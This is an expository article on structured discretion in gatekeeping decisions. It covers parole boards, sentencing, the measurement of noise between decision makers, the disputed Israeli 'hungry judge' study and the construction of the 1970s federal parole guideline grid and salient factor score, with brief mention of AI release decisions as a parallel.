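# Structured discretion and published criteria in parole, sentencing and AI release decisions

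## Gatekeeping decisions and the idea of structured discretion

A gatekeeping decision is a case-by-case decision to let something potentially harmful through or hold it back. Criminal justice depends on several such decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. After a conviction, a judge sets the sentence, and in many American states a parole board later decides when the prisoner leaves. These officials have discretion, meaning that the law allows them more than one outcome. Structured discretion is a middle course between unrestricted discretion and a fixed rule. The official still judges each case, but within written criteria, and must give reasons for going outside them.

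### Who decides, and on what information

In pretrial release, a judge or magistrate asks whether the defendant is likely to return for trial and whether he is dangerous in the meantime. The hearing may last a few minutes. The judge has the charge, the criminal record and, in many places, a risk score, which uses recorded facts to estimate the chance of a bad outcome. A defendant who is wrongly released may miss a court date or commit a new crime, while one who is wrongly detained is jailed without a conviction and often loses a job.

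In sentencing, the judge picks a punishment from the range that the legislature allows for the offense, usually after reading a probation officer's report on the offender. Ranges differ from state to state, partly by design. The encyclopedia entry *Sentencing* gives the example of burglary, for which one state might prescribe five to seven years and another seven to ten. A judge can err by freeing someone who then commits a crime that a longer sentence would have prevented, at least for a time, or by imprisoning someone for years after they have stopped being a danger.

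Parole is release from prison before the sentence ends, on condition that the prisoner obeys certain rules for the rest of it. Where parole exists, the judge's sentence largely sets the maximum, and the parole board decides how long the prisoner actually serves. Few people make these decisions. *The Future of Parole Release* (Rhine, Petersilia and Reitz, 2016) counted 340 board members in 46 states, who approved 187,035 releases in 2013. Governors appoint most of them, and only eight states required at least a bachelor's degree. The legal test for release is usually loose. Leah Wang of the Prison Policy Initiative, a group that campaigns against mass incarceration, compared 35 states for *Parole in Perspective* (2025) and found that 24 of them require "a reasonable probability" that the prisoner will obey the law, or a very similar standard.

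Parole boards differ considerably in how much they know about a prisoner. *The Decision to Grant or Deny Parole* (Dawson, 1966) drew on field observation in three states in 1956 and 1957. The Kansas board had a short description of the offense, the sentence, the disciplinary record and a note of any charges pending elsewhere. The Michigan and Wisconsin boards also had reports from prison staff on the prisoner's progress and therapy, so they could consider changes in attitude that the Kansas board could not see. Even boards with long files may have little time to read them. The official inquiry into the Attica prison uprising, which Judge Mansfield quoted at length in *Johnson v. Chairman of New York State Board of Parole* (1974), reported that New York panels took an average of 5.9 minutes to read a file of up to 150 pages, interview the prisoner and decide.

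Whether to release an AI model is a newer decision of the same form. Release means making the model available outside the company that built it, to selected partners or to the public. The company decides, although in the United States the federal government now reviews some of the most capable models first.

### Two errors, one of them visible

A gatekeeper can approve a case that turns out badly or refuse one that would have turned out well. These errors leave very different evidence, but both matter. A prisoner wrongly refused parole loses work, family life and friendships, which Judge Fahy (1974), in *Childs v. United States Board of Parole*, described in the Supreme Court's phrase as a "grievous loss".

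Suppose that 100 prisoners apply for parole and that 10 of them would commit a serious crime if released. The board releases 40, of whom 2 commit such a crime. Those 2 mistakes go on record, with identifiable victims. Of the 60 prisoners the board refused, 8 would have offended and 52 would not, but nobody can tell which, because none of them was released. If the board instead refused everyone, its recorded mistakes would fall to zero, but its wrong refusals would rise from 52 to 90. Most refused prisoners leave eventually, but their later conduct doesn't show whether the refusal was wrong, since one who stays out of trouble may have been safe all along or may have grown safer with age.

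Officials face consequences mainly for wrong releases, because a wrong refusal cannot lead to a comparably visible event. Rhine and colleagues write that board members risk little by holding a prisoner past his eligibility date but face catastrophe if a single parolee commits a horrible crime. In December 2010, a Massachusetts parolee who had been serving a life sentence killed a police officer. The governor ordered an inquiry, after which the board's chair, the members who had voted for the release and the executive director resigned.

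Procedure can add to the imbalance. In the states Dawson studied, administrative review, where it existed, covered only decisions to grant parole. Wisconsin's reviewing official had in recent years vetoed one grant because the crime had received heavy publicity and the prisoner had served a fairly short time. All this gives boards a motive for caution but does not prove that they refuse parole too often. Some have granted more releases under the same pressures; California, for example, approved 119 releases of life-term prisoners in 2007 and 902 in 2014.

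### Davis, Frankel and the case for structure

The classic statement of structured discretion is *Discretionary Justice* (1969), by Kenneth Culp Davis, a professor of administrative law at the University of Chicago. Davis thought the worst injustice lay in informal choices that seldom reached the formal hearings or court review on which lawyers of the time concentrated. He placed parole boards, along with police and prosecutors, among the agencies where "the usual quality of justice is relatively low", a passage that Remington singled out in his 1969 review of the book.

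Davis wanted governments to abolish unnecessary discretion and to confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits, chiefly by rules. Structuring it means governing how the official chooses within those limits, and checking it means having a second official review the first official's decision. His instruments for structuring were open plans, policy statements, rules, findings, reasons and precedents, together with fair informal procedure. Open rules let applicants know in advance which facts count. Open findings record which facts the official accepted, and open reasons connect those facts to the outcome. Open precedents let later applicants hold the agency to its earlier decisions. Davis wrote that the goal was the optimum degree of these controls for each power in each set of circumstances, not the maximum.

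Davis criticized the United States Board of Parole, which then decided on the release of federal prisoners. Congress had told the Board to release a prisoner only if he would probably obey the law and if release was "not incompatible with the welfare of society". *Federal Parole Procedures* (Johnson, 1973), a study for a federal advisory body on administrative procedure, summarizes Davis's complaint that the Board had never announced a rule or standard to interpret those phrases, or even disclosed which factors it considered. Davis could imagine nothing "more cruel, inhuman, and frustrating" than serving time without knowing what the Board would measure.

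In California, Robert Sturm spent 22 years in prison for the murder of two deputy sheriffs. His partner, who had fired all the shots, won parole before him. When Sturm asked why the state's board kept refusing him, the chairman replied that decisions rested on "innumerable factors". In December 1972 the board refused him again and this time recorded a reason, that he had been the leader and the more sophisticated of the two. Its policy required it to withhold that reason from Sturm and his lawyer. Sturm had already disputed that he was the leader, but he could not have known that the decision depended on it. In *In re Sturm*, Chief Justice Wright (1974) held for a unanimous court that the board had denied Sturm due process.

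In 1971 the federal Board answered its critics by publishing a list of the factors it considered, including the offense, the prior record, conduct in prison and plans for release. Johnson granted that the list gave some indication of what the Board would consider, but showed that it settled little. It gave the factors no weights. It included "religion" without indicating which way religion counted, and "length of sentence" without explaining what the Board did when one judge sentenced far more heavily than another. A prisoner could not tell from the list when he would get out. The Board introduced numerical guidelines soon afterwards.

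Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, made a parallel complaint about his own profession in *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973). Legislatures typically fixed a high maximum and let the judge choose any term below it. They did not settle whether the judge should aim at retribution, deterrence or reform. Judges seldom had to explain a sentence, and appeal courts seldom reviewed its length. Frankel called the result lawless, meaning that judges had almost no law to apply. An offender's years in prison could therefore depend on which judge drew the case. He proposed a permanent commission to write sentencing rules, a checklist of factors with numerical grading where possible, and appeals against sentences. He also valued a duty to explain because it "promotes thought by the decider", a phrase that Mansfield borrowed.

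*Prosecutorial discretion in international criminal justice* (C. J. Davis, 2022) credits Kenneth Culp Davis with starting the spread of rules in sentencing and parole reform in the 1970s.

### The case against fixed rules

A rule can refer only to facts that the people who wrote it thought of beforehand. Two cases may match on all of those facts but differ on something more important, and the rule will still treat them alike. Dawson describes a 23-year-old car thief who had violated parole within four months and then escaped from prison. Any rule based on his record would have kept him in prison. The board talked to him, read a psychologist's report that he had come to understand his own behavior, and voted unanimously to release him. California's board, by contrast, for a time automatically rejected anyone convicted of selling narcotics. The state's supreme court struck down that policy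 in 1972 because it turned the hearing into a formality.

Fixed rules also push discretion somewhere else. Michigan law set a 20-year minimum sentence for selling narcotics. Dawson found that prosecutors routinely let defendants plead guilty to possession instead, for which the judge could choose the minimum. This moved the choice to the prosecutor's office, where it was harder to see.

The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970), in a review of *Discretionary Justice*, took this objection further. Davis, he wrote, had examined how a lack of rules produces injustice but neglected the injustice that rules themselves produce. An official with many rules can choose which to apply, so more detailed rules may increase discretion. Reiss thought the armed forces were notorious for both making too many rules and applying them arbitrarily. Moreover, judgment about individual cases is central to the work of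 professionals such as doctors and teachers. Reiss's most damaging point was that Davis offered no before-and-after comparison of an agency that had adopted his methods, and no way to find the "optimum degree" of structure that he recommended.

These objections apply more to rigid rules than to structured discretion, which lets a board make an exception for the reformed car thief if it explains why. It remains unclear whether officials who depart from a rule are responding to real differences in danger or to their own mood, workload and personal outlook. Davis and Reiss could not settle that by argument, as Reiss acknowledged when he called these empirical questions.

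### Consistency, accuracy, severity and transparency

Complaints about gatekeepers often mix four properties that can vary separately. Consistency means that similar cases get similar decisions, whoever decides them. Accuracy means approving the cases that would turn out well and refusing those that would not. Severity is how often the gatekeeper refuses, or how long the sentences are. Transparency is how much outsiders can learn about the criteria, the reasons and the results.

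A board that refused everyone would be perfectly consistent and as severe as possible, and it could be entirely transparent by publishing its one rule. With the 100 applicants in the example above, it would decide 10 cases correctly. A board that released everyone would be just as consistent and would decide 90 correctly, but 10 serious crimes would follow. Counting correct decisions is therefore not enough to judge a board, because someone must also decide how many wrong refusals are as bad as one wrong approval.

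Real boards also combine these properties in unexpected ways. New York's board was hardly severe in 1972, when it released 75.4 percent of the prisoners who came before it. Yet it refused some prisoners with good conduct records and released others with many infractions, without explaining why. Prisoners attributed the results to "corruption and chance". Grant rates, the share of parole hearings that end in approval, measure only severity. In Wang's survey they range from 4 percent in South Carolina to 76 percent in Wyoming. This gap does not show which board is more accurate, because the boards see different prisoners and count hearings differently.

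Greater transparency does not necessarily bring leniency. Johnson warned that prisoners might fare worse if the federal Board stated its policies on length of imprisonment, because an official can more easily show mercy in a single case than defend a general policy of mercy in public.

### Publishing criteria and making them bind

Anyone who writes criteria for a gatekeeper must decide whether to publish them and, separately, how strongly they bind. The usual options are advisory guidelines, which officials may ignore; presumptive guidelines, which they must follow unless they give reasons not to; and mandatory guidelines, which they must follow in every case. If presumptive and mandatory guidelines both count as binding, criteria can be published or unpublished and binding or advisory, and all four combinations have existed.

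Hawaii has published, binding parole criteria. The board must parole a prisoner whom the state's risk assessment rates as low-risk, unless he falls under a listed exception or the board shows good cause to refuse. Such a rule works only if the board follows it. New Jersey has had a presumption of release since 1979, but experts cited by Wang call the system "fatally flawed", partly because the board does not uphold the presumption.

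West Virginia publishes its parole guidelines, but the board does not have to follow them. As in Alabama, the board's grant rate was far below the rate the guidelines recommended in every month that Wang charted. Because the guidelines are published, anyone can see this gap.

Banking regulation offers an example of criteria that bind without being public. In *Administrative Procedure in the Regulation of Banking*, Davis accused the federal banking agencies of keeping "secret evidence, secret law, and secret policy". Secret law can make an agency's decisions quite consistent, but a bank that loses under it cannot argue that the rule is bad or that the agency misapplied it.

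In the early 1970s, New York's parole board had no published or binding criteria. Mansfield noted that it apparently followed some criteria in practice but had never written them down. A prisoner who was refused parole could not find out whether the panel had applied its usual criteria, changed them or overlooked them.

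## How to measure inconsistency between decision makers

Testing the New York prisoners' complaint that parole depended on chance requires separating differences between officials from differences between their cases. Researchers give many officials the same file, compare officials who receive their cases at random, or adjust statistically for the facts on record.

### Bias and noise

If four parole examiners read the same file and decide that the prisoner should serve 12, 16, 20 and 24 months, the mean is 18 months. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here the squared distances are 36, 4, 4 and 36, which average 20, so the standard deviation is about 4.5 months. The six pairs of examiners differ by 6.7 months on average. This average difference is easier to explain to outsiders, since it is how much a prisoner's term would typically change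 if he were assigned a different examiner.

Nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate either number. Now suppose that the right answer was 15 months. The examiners are 3 months too high on average, which is their bias, and they also scatter around their own average, which is noise. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, used a standard formula to combine the two in *Noise* (2021):

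mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here that gives 9 + 20 = 29. The squares of the individual errors (−3, 1, 5 and 9 months) also average 29. Reducing noise therefore reduces total error if the bias stays the same, even when nobody knows what the bias is.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein further divide noise into three parts. Some officials are more severe than others overall (level noise). Officials also react differently to particular cases, so that one is hard on fraud and another on robbery (pattern noise). The same official may also decide the same case differently on another day (occasion noise). The squares of the three parts add up to the square of the total noise. A second file for the same four examiners shows how to separate the parts.

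| Examiner | File 1 (months) | File 2 (months) | Examiner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| B | 16 | 28 | 22 |
| C | 20 | 44 | 32 |
| D | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| Mean | 18 | 36 | 27 |

The squared noise is 20 on the first file and 32 on the second, an average of 26. The examiners' own averages differ from the overall mean of 27 months by 3, 5, 5 and 3 months. The squares of those differences average 17, which is the level noise. The remaining 9 is pattern noise, plus any occasion noise. Examiner A, for example, looks lenient on the first file but is exactly average on the second. Isolating occasion noise would require the examiners to decide the same files again without recognizing them.

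The parts need different remedies. A board can reduce level noise by showing members how their averages compare, but this will not resolve disagreements about which facts matter.

### Giving many officials the same file

The most direct way to measure inconsistency is to have each official read the same file and decide alone. Any difference in their decisions must then come from the officials.

In an early study from 1974, described by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, federal judges read reports based largely on 20 real cases and gave the sentences they would impose. Differences of several years were common, and in one case the harshest and most lenient sentences were more than 17 years apart. A few judges were consistently severe or lenient. Others were relatively easy on drug traffickers and hard on white-collar offenders, or the reverse. The judges also disagreed about some of the issues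 the cases raised, but the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, concluded in its report on the study that settling those disagreements would do little to reduce disparity.

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, applied the design nationwide. Interviewers visited 264 federal trial judges in late 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them. Each judge sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders to any combination of prison, supervision and fine. Each file listed seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, his criminal record, whether he led or followed, whether he pleaded guilty, the amount of money, and either the use of a weapon or membership in a criminal organization. The researchers used only extreme values, such as no record or a dozen arrests, and balanced them across the files to separate each fact's effect.

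The average prison term was 84 months. Differences between the cases accounted for 45 percent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in prison terms, and differences in the judges' general severity, called level noise, accounted for 21 percent. The other 34 percent came from interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. About 23 of those 34 points were pattern noise, which arose because judges gave different weight to the same fact, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Judges therefore accounted for at least 44 percent of the variance, almost as much as the cases did. The remaining 11 points combine more complicated interactions with occasion noise, which the study could not isolate because each judge saw each file only once.

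Judges agreed even less about fines and supervised time. The facts of the case explained 4 percent of the variance in fines, while the judges' general severity explained 38 percent. For supervised time, the figures were 1 percent and 55 percent.

Some of the disagreement was about what a sentence is for, a question Frankel had complained that legislatures never settled. The interviewers asked each judge to name the main goal in four of the cases. A majority named the same goal in only 3 of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender from committing more crimes tended to choose longer prison terms, and those who hoped to reform him tended to choose shorter ones. But the judges named the goal after choosing the sentence, so they may have picked it to justify their choice.

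The judges knew that nobody would go to prison, and they had far less information than a real report contains. More facts might have brought them closer together, although Clancy and colleagues cite earlier research in which sentencing and parole officials relied on only about five factors. The percentages also depend on the choice of files. The sixteen files were built from extremes, so they differ more than an ordinary week's cases do, which raises the share of variance that the cases explain. If a parole board tested itself on borderline files, differences between its members would explain a larger share, even if they were no less consistent than these judges.

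### Comparing officials who receive cases at random

Some courts assign cases at random, which allows researchers to study real decisions. If two judges draw from the same pool, they should receive about the same mix of offenses, criminal records and other facts over many cases, including facts nobody wrote down. A lasting difference in their average sentences then reflects the judges.

The researcher first has to confirm that cases were assigned at random. Judges should be compared only within the same courthouse and period, and the recorded facts of their cases should be similar. The researcher then has to allow for chance. Suppose two parole panels each hear 100 randomly assigned cases and are equally likely to approve any given one, with a true grant rate of 40 percent. Their observed grant rates will differ by more than 13 points about one time in 20 by chance alone. With 1,000 cases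 each, the equivalent gap is about 4 points. Small boards may need years of decisions before a comparison is informative.

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research group that collects federal records, compared judges in the same district using more than 370,000 cases from fiscal years 2007 to 2011. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing* reports that typical sentences for similar cases could differ greatly between judges. How much of this difference comes from the judges depends on how each district assigned its cases. In *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, TRAC cautions that differences between judges are not necessarily unwarranted, because judges need some discretion to respond to individual cases.

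Averages can also hide inconsistency. Suppose one judge gives drug traffickers two years and fraudsters six, and a colleague does the opposite. If each hears equal numbers of both, both judges average four years, yet every defendant's sentence depends on which judge hears the case. In the 1981 study, comparing averages would have detected the 21 percent of variance that came from general severity but missed the 23 percent that came from judges weighing facts differently. Researchers can look for such patterns by comparing judges separately for each type of crime, but each comparison then includes fewer cases and is more affected by chance.

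### Adjusting for recorded facts

Many institutions do not assign cases to officials at random. A parole panel may hear cases from only one prison, or an agency may send its hardest files to its most experienced examiner. Researchers then have to estimate how each official would have decided a comparable set of cases. They usually do this with regression, which estimates from past cases how much each recorded fact changes the outcome. They use those estimates to predict the outcome of every case, then compare officials by how far their decisions depart from the predictions.

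A comparison can mistake a difference in cases for inconsistency when officials saw facts that the database lacks. Suppose two panels each approve 60 percent of prisoners who have a favorable psychologist's report and 20 percent of the rest. At the first panel's prison, 75 percent of prisoners have a favorable report, and at the second panel's prison, 25 percent do. The first panel will approve 50 percent of its cases and the second 30 percent. If the database records the crime and the criminal record but not the report, the first panel will appear 20 percentage points more lenient, and adjusting for the recorded facts may not correct this.

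Adjustment can also conceal real inconsistency. Dawson found that Michigan prosecutors let some narcotics sellers plead guilty to possession. A researcher who adjusted for the final charge would treat two people who had done the same thing as different cases, so the results would not show the effect of the prosecutor's choice.

Researchers can partly guard against missing facts by checking how much the estimate of inconsistency changes as they add recorded facts. If adding important facts hardly changes the estimate, missing facts would need a much larger influence to explain it away. This reasoning depends on the assumption that the missing facts resemble the recorded ones.

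### The Israeli parole study

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a famous study of Israeli parole hearings, looked for occasion noise in 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The study depends heavily on both random case order and statistical adjustment. The judges led two boards that handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests. They heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a morning snack and for lunch. Prisoners won about 65 percent of rulings at the start of a session and almost none at the end. The rate returned to about 65 percent after each break.

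Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easiest option, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Consistent with this, approvals took longer than refusals (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and had longer written rulings. But the researchers did not measure fatigue and could not separate the effect of food from that of rest.

Their conclusion holds only if strong and weak cases were spread evenly through each session. They reported that cases were heard in the order the lawyers arrived, that the lawyers could not watch earlier hearings, and that the judge knew nothing about the next case when deciding to take a break. The decline also remained after they adjusted for the severity of the crime, earlier imprisonment, time served and rehabilitation plans.

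Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this explanation of the order effect. They gathered 227 decisions from 12 hearing days and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge, and prison and court staff. They learned that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers. The success rate could therefore fall during a session without any change in the judge, because weaker cases tended to come later. The original analysis had not adjusted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

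Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (2011) made that adjustment and still found a decline, but did not report whether it was as steep. Legal representation alone could hardly explain the whole pattern. By the critics' figures, the rate of favorable rulings would fall from 35 percent to 15 percent in a session that moved from represented to unrepresented prisoners, while the observed rate fell from 65 percent to nearly zero.

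Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used a simulation to show that approval rates can fall before a break even if cases come in random order and the judge never tires or errs. In the simulation, 36 percent of cases deserve approval, and the judge has an hour per session. The judge takes the break early if the next case looks too long for the time left, which tends to postpone approvals because they take longer. With five minutes left, 12 percent of the deserving cases would fit, compared with 46 percent of the others, so only about 13 percent of the cases started at that point end in approval. The postponed cases then open the next session and raise its early approval rate.

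The simulated rate fell almost to zero, much like the real one, but it started at about 45 percent instead of 65. The simulation also assumes that the judge can roughly guess how long the next case will take. Without that assumption, the rate fell by about 15 points, and only when Glöckner discarded the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as the original study did, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before. Time management could therefore explain part of the decline but probably not all of it.

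He also doubted that fatigue could have such a large effect. The drop from 65 to 5 percent equals about two standard deviations, whereas 23 laboratories jointly testing the theory of mental depletion found an effect of 0.04. *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, an essay in Nautilus, goes further and recommends dismissing the finding on its size alone. The size of the drop is a good reason to reject fatigue as the full explanation, but it does not rule out a smaller effect.

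Two of the original researchers later studied the same setting again with new data. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008 and found that the approval rate fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent during a session. Prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, but the rate fell both for those with a lawyer and for those without. Eleven other characteristics showed no clear relation to position in the session. Hearings were about as long at the start of a session as at the end, which counts against Glöckner's explanation. Dropping the first three or the last three cases reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Meier, Levav and colleagues estimate that unrecorded facts would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the decline.

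The two studies also counted cases differently. The 2011 figures count postponements as refusals, and they made up nearly half of the refusals. The 2025 analysis leaves postponements out, although they too became more common later in a session. This difference in counting may explain some of the gap between "almost none" and 30 percent.

It is still unclear how the boards ordered their cases. The 2011 study attributes the order to when lawyers arrived, and its critics say cases were grouped by prison, while officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set the order at random. Outsiders cannot check because a confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from sharing the files. A moderate decline seems likely, but the fall from 65 percent to nearly zero cannot be reliably attributed to hunger or fatigue. A board can test for this problem by randomizing the order of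 each day's cases, recording that order and comparing early cases with late ones.

### Consistency and accuracy

All three designs measure disagreement rather than error. Reducing noise improves decisions only if it does not introduce a larger bias. If the right term in the first example is 15 months and a new rule makes all four examiners choose 24, the noise disappears but the mean squared error rises from 29 to 81.

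Mean squared error is also an imperfect measure for gatekeeping decisions, because it gives the same weight to a term that is six months too long as to one that is six months too short. A parole board may consider one error worse than the other.

Researchers can get some of the missing evidence about wrong refusals when luck decides which of two similar prisoners goes free, by comparing what happens to them afterward. Meier and colleagues treated a prisoner's position in the session as a matter of luck. For each place later in the session, a prisoner was about 1.4 percentage points less likely to win parole and about 0.9 points more likely to return to prison by 2013. This suggests that the boards were too strict in borderline cases, at least if the aim was to reduce reoffending. But it implies that parole cut a borderline prisoner's chance of returning to prison by 64 points, which is hard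 to believe when only 42 percent of all the prisoners studied returned. The margin of error allows for an effect as small as about 13 points, and the estimate is invalid if the weaker cases did in fact come last.

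## Writing the criteria: the federal parole guidelines and later models

Unweighted lists of parole factors existed long before the United States Board of Parole published one in 1971. *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making* (Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues, 1974) reprints a Massachusetts list from 1923 whose nine entries include the seriousness of the offense, a job to go to and the prisoner's appearance at the interview. In January 1973 Maurice Sigler, the federal Board's chairman, conceded that parole boards did not know how they weighed these factors, or even whether a good military record outweighed a drinking problem.

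Requiring officials to give reasons does not establish how much weight each factor should carry. The Parole Decision-Making Project, a research group that worked with the Board, explained why in its 1973 report *Paroling Policy Guidelines*. Suppose a board refuses parole to two similar bank robbers because each might break the law again and because release would make the crime seem less serious. It tells one to come back in three years and the other in five. The reasons do not explain why the waits differ. Where minimum sentences are short, a parole board mainly decides when prisoners leave, so its criteria must determine how long they serve.

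### Parole without written criteria

Some defenders of parole thought the Board already made punishment more even, because one small body reviewed the sentences of many judges. Michael Gottfredson (1979), in *Parole Board Decision Making*, tested this claim on 2,833 adults who left federal prisons between 1970 and 1972, before the guidelines. Their maximum sentences averaged 52 months, and they served an average of 27.

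If the Board was evening out sentences, time served should have varied less than sentences, relative to the average, and depended more on the offense and criminal record. The standard deviation was modestly lower for time served, at 80 percent of the average compared with 93 percent for sentences. Offense and record explained about 40 percent of the variation in both. Gottfredson also analyzed 746 prisoners whose judges had left the earliest release date to the Board, and found that offense and record explained 45 percent of the variation in their sentences but only 39 percent of the variation in their time served.

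He then compared prisoners with similar offenses and records. In five of seven groups, relative variation hardly changed between sentence and release, but it fell noticeably for small forgeries and draft law violations.

The Board also made little use of the prisoner's behavior in prison, which it alone could see. Gottfredson found that punishments and escapes explained 8 percent of the variation in time served that remained after he accounted for sentence length. However, only 17 percent of the prisoners had been punished, and he had no usable data on treatment programs.

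Some of the unexplained variation may have had good reasons that the files did not record. If the Board gave those reasons more weight than the judges did, it could have reduced disparity without the reduction appearing in these figures. Gottfredson thought a large and consistent effect would still have appeared. He concluded that a second look by a smaller group is unlikely to reduce disparity unless the group has explicit guidelines and a duty to use them. His data could not show whether guidelines would succeed.

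### Building the grid from past decisions

The researchers began by asking Board members to rate real cases as they decided them, over six months. The decisions depended mainly on the severity of the offense, the parole prognosis (how likely the prisoner was to stay out of trouble) and behavior in prison. The researchers could use the severity and prognosis ratings alone to predict fairly accurately how long the Board would make a young offender wait for a review. At the review itself, discipline in prison mattered most.

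The Board had a practical use for this finding. Under heavy criticism, it planned to delegate routine cases to a larger staff of hearing examiners in regional offices, and it needed a way to control their decisions. The researchers suggested that members rank the offenses themselves and choose a term for each level of risk. Members doubted they could do this before they had some experience with guidelines, so they asked instead for a grid that reflected the Board's decisions over the previous two years.

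The researchers built it as follows:

1. For each type of offense, they calculated the median time that prisoners had served.
2. They grouped offenses with similar medians into six levels of severity.
3. They divided prisoners into four bands of prognosis and calculated the median time served for each combination of severity and prognosis.
4. Two staff members smoothed out irregularities by eye.
5. They added and subtracted a few months to turn each median into a range.

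The width of the ranges came from informal talks with members and examiners, and the researchers admitted that it was arbitrary. The adult grid, after the first revision, gave these ranges in months, including time in jail:

| Severity of offense | Very good prognosis | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (minor theft) | 6–10 | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Low moderate (forgery under $1,000) | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–25 |
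| Moderate (simple car theft) | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
| High (organized car theft) | 16–20 | 20–26 | 26–32 | 32–38 |
| Very high (armed robbery) | 26–36 | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |
| Greatest (kidnapping, willful homicide) | none | none | none | none |

The bottom row has no ranges because the Board saw few such cases and they differed too much from one another. Examiners had to extrapolate from the row above. Young offenders had a separate grid, with shorter terms for the more serious offenses.

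The grid also shows how offense severity and prognosis combine, which readers could not have learned from the Board's list of factors. Measured from the middle of each range, a poor prognosis instead of a very good one adds 6 months for a low-severity offense and 29 months for a very high-severity one.

The Board started a pilot in October 1972 at five northeastern prisons, which accounted for about a fifth of its cases. It extended the guidelines to all federal parole decisions at the end of 1973.

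### The salient factor score

A number called the salient factor score determines the prognosis band. It runs from 0 to 11, and a higher score means better prospects. Hoffman (1975), in *Federal Parole Guidelines*, a report by the Board's own research unit, lists its nine items. A prisoner gets 2 points for having no earlier convictions, 1 point for one or two, and none for three or more. Earlier incarcerations count in the same way. Each of the other seven items is worth 1 point:

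- He was at least 18 when first committed to an institution.
- His present offense did not involve car theft.
- He has never had parole revoked or been committed for a new offense while on parole.
- He has no history of dependence on heroin or other opiates.
- He finished 12th grade or has an equivalent certificate.
- He worked or studied full time for at least six months of his last two years in the community.
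- He plans to live with his wife or children after release.

To find these items, the researchers took a random sample of 2,483 people released in 1970 and followed each for two years through FBI records. The sample included people who left prison only because their sentences required it, so it was not limited to prisoners the Board had thought safe. A favorable outcome meant no return to prison for a parole violation and no new conviction with a sentence of 60 days or more. The researchers used 902 cases to choose nine items from more than sixty, then tested the score on the other 1,581.

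| Score | Prognosis | Favorable outcomes in the 902 cases used to build the score | Favorable outcomes in the 1,581 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | Very good | 93.0% | 91.2% |
| 6–8 | Good | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| 4–5 | Fair | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| 0–3 | Poor | 49.8% | 55.4% |

A score fitted to one set of cases usually separates new cases less well. Here the gap between the top and bottom bands shrank from 43 points to 36, but the bands stayed in the same order. The label "poor" is misleading because more than half of the test cases in that band turned out well. Under the grid, prisoners in this band serve the longest terms for any given offense, so many who would have stayed out of trouble are kept in prison.

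The simple arithmetic suited the prison files, which Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues found so unreliable that cruder statistical methods could work better in practice than refined ones. The first version of the score, which the Board used in the pilot, was even cruder, with eleven items worth 1 point each, including a point for having codefendants.

### From the score to written reasons

Hoffman gives the example of a prisoner who committed a $10,000 forgery. The guidelines rate forgery of $1,000 to $19,999 as moderate severity. The prisoner's score of 6 is a good prognosis, so the grid gives a range of 16 to 20 months. He has served 12 months. The examiners find no reason to depart from the range and schedule a review in six months, when he will have served 18.

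Within 15 working days the prisoner receives a notice with his severity rating, his points on each item, the guideline range and the finding that a departure is not warranted. He can check the arithmetic and appeal if an examiner has miscounted. He also knows roughly when he will be released if he behaves. In the first half of 1975 the Board held 3,290 scheduled reviews like his, and 81 percent ended in parole. In another 11 percent, the Board held the prisoner longer, citing breaches of discipline.

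The guidelines were presumptive, and examiners could depart from them in either direction. Examiners could also override the score if they thought a prisoner was a better or worse risk than it indicated. Hoffman's second example is a man who stole several cars. His offense rates as high severity, his score is 4, and the guideline range is 26 to 32 months. The examiners go above the range because he belonged to a large criminal conspiracy and had two serious disciplinary infractions.

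This notice is less satisfactory than the forger's. The car thefts raised the severity rating, lowered the man's score by a point and then, as part of a conspiracy, helped justify a departure from the guideline range. The notice also doesn't show how many months each reason added. The problem of the two bank robbers returns once examiners leave the range.

In the first half of 1975 the Board held 5,993 initial hearings, and 16.2 percent of the decisions fell outside the guidelines, 8.7 percent below and 7.5 percent above. Examiners usually went below because of mitigating facts about the offense, exceptional progress in prison programs, time already served in state custody or serious illness. They went above mainly because of aggravating facts, bad conduct or unfinished programs.

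The conformance rate was therefore 83.8 percent, but that figure counts a decision as within the guidelines whenever the prisoner's sentence dictated it. For example, the Board could not release a man before he had served the minimum term his judge had set, even if the grid recommended earlier release. Hoffman does not give the number of such cases. If there were 1,000, departures would make up 19.4 percent of the decisions in which the Board had a choice. In the first four months of the pilot, only 63 percent of recommendations had matched the guidelines. The score, the list of offenses and the prisons covered all changed in between, so the rise does not prove that examiners became more consistent.

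### Keeping the guidelines up to date

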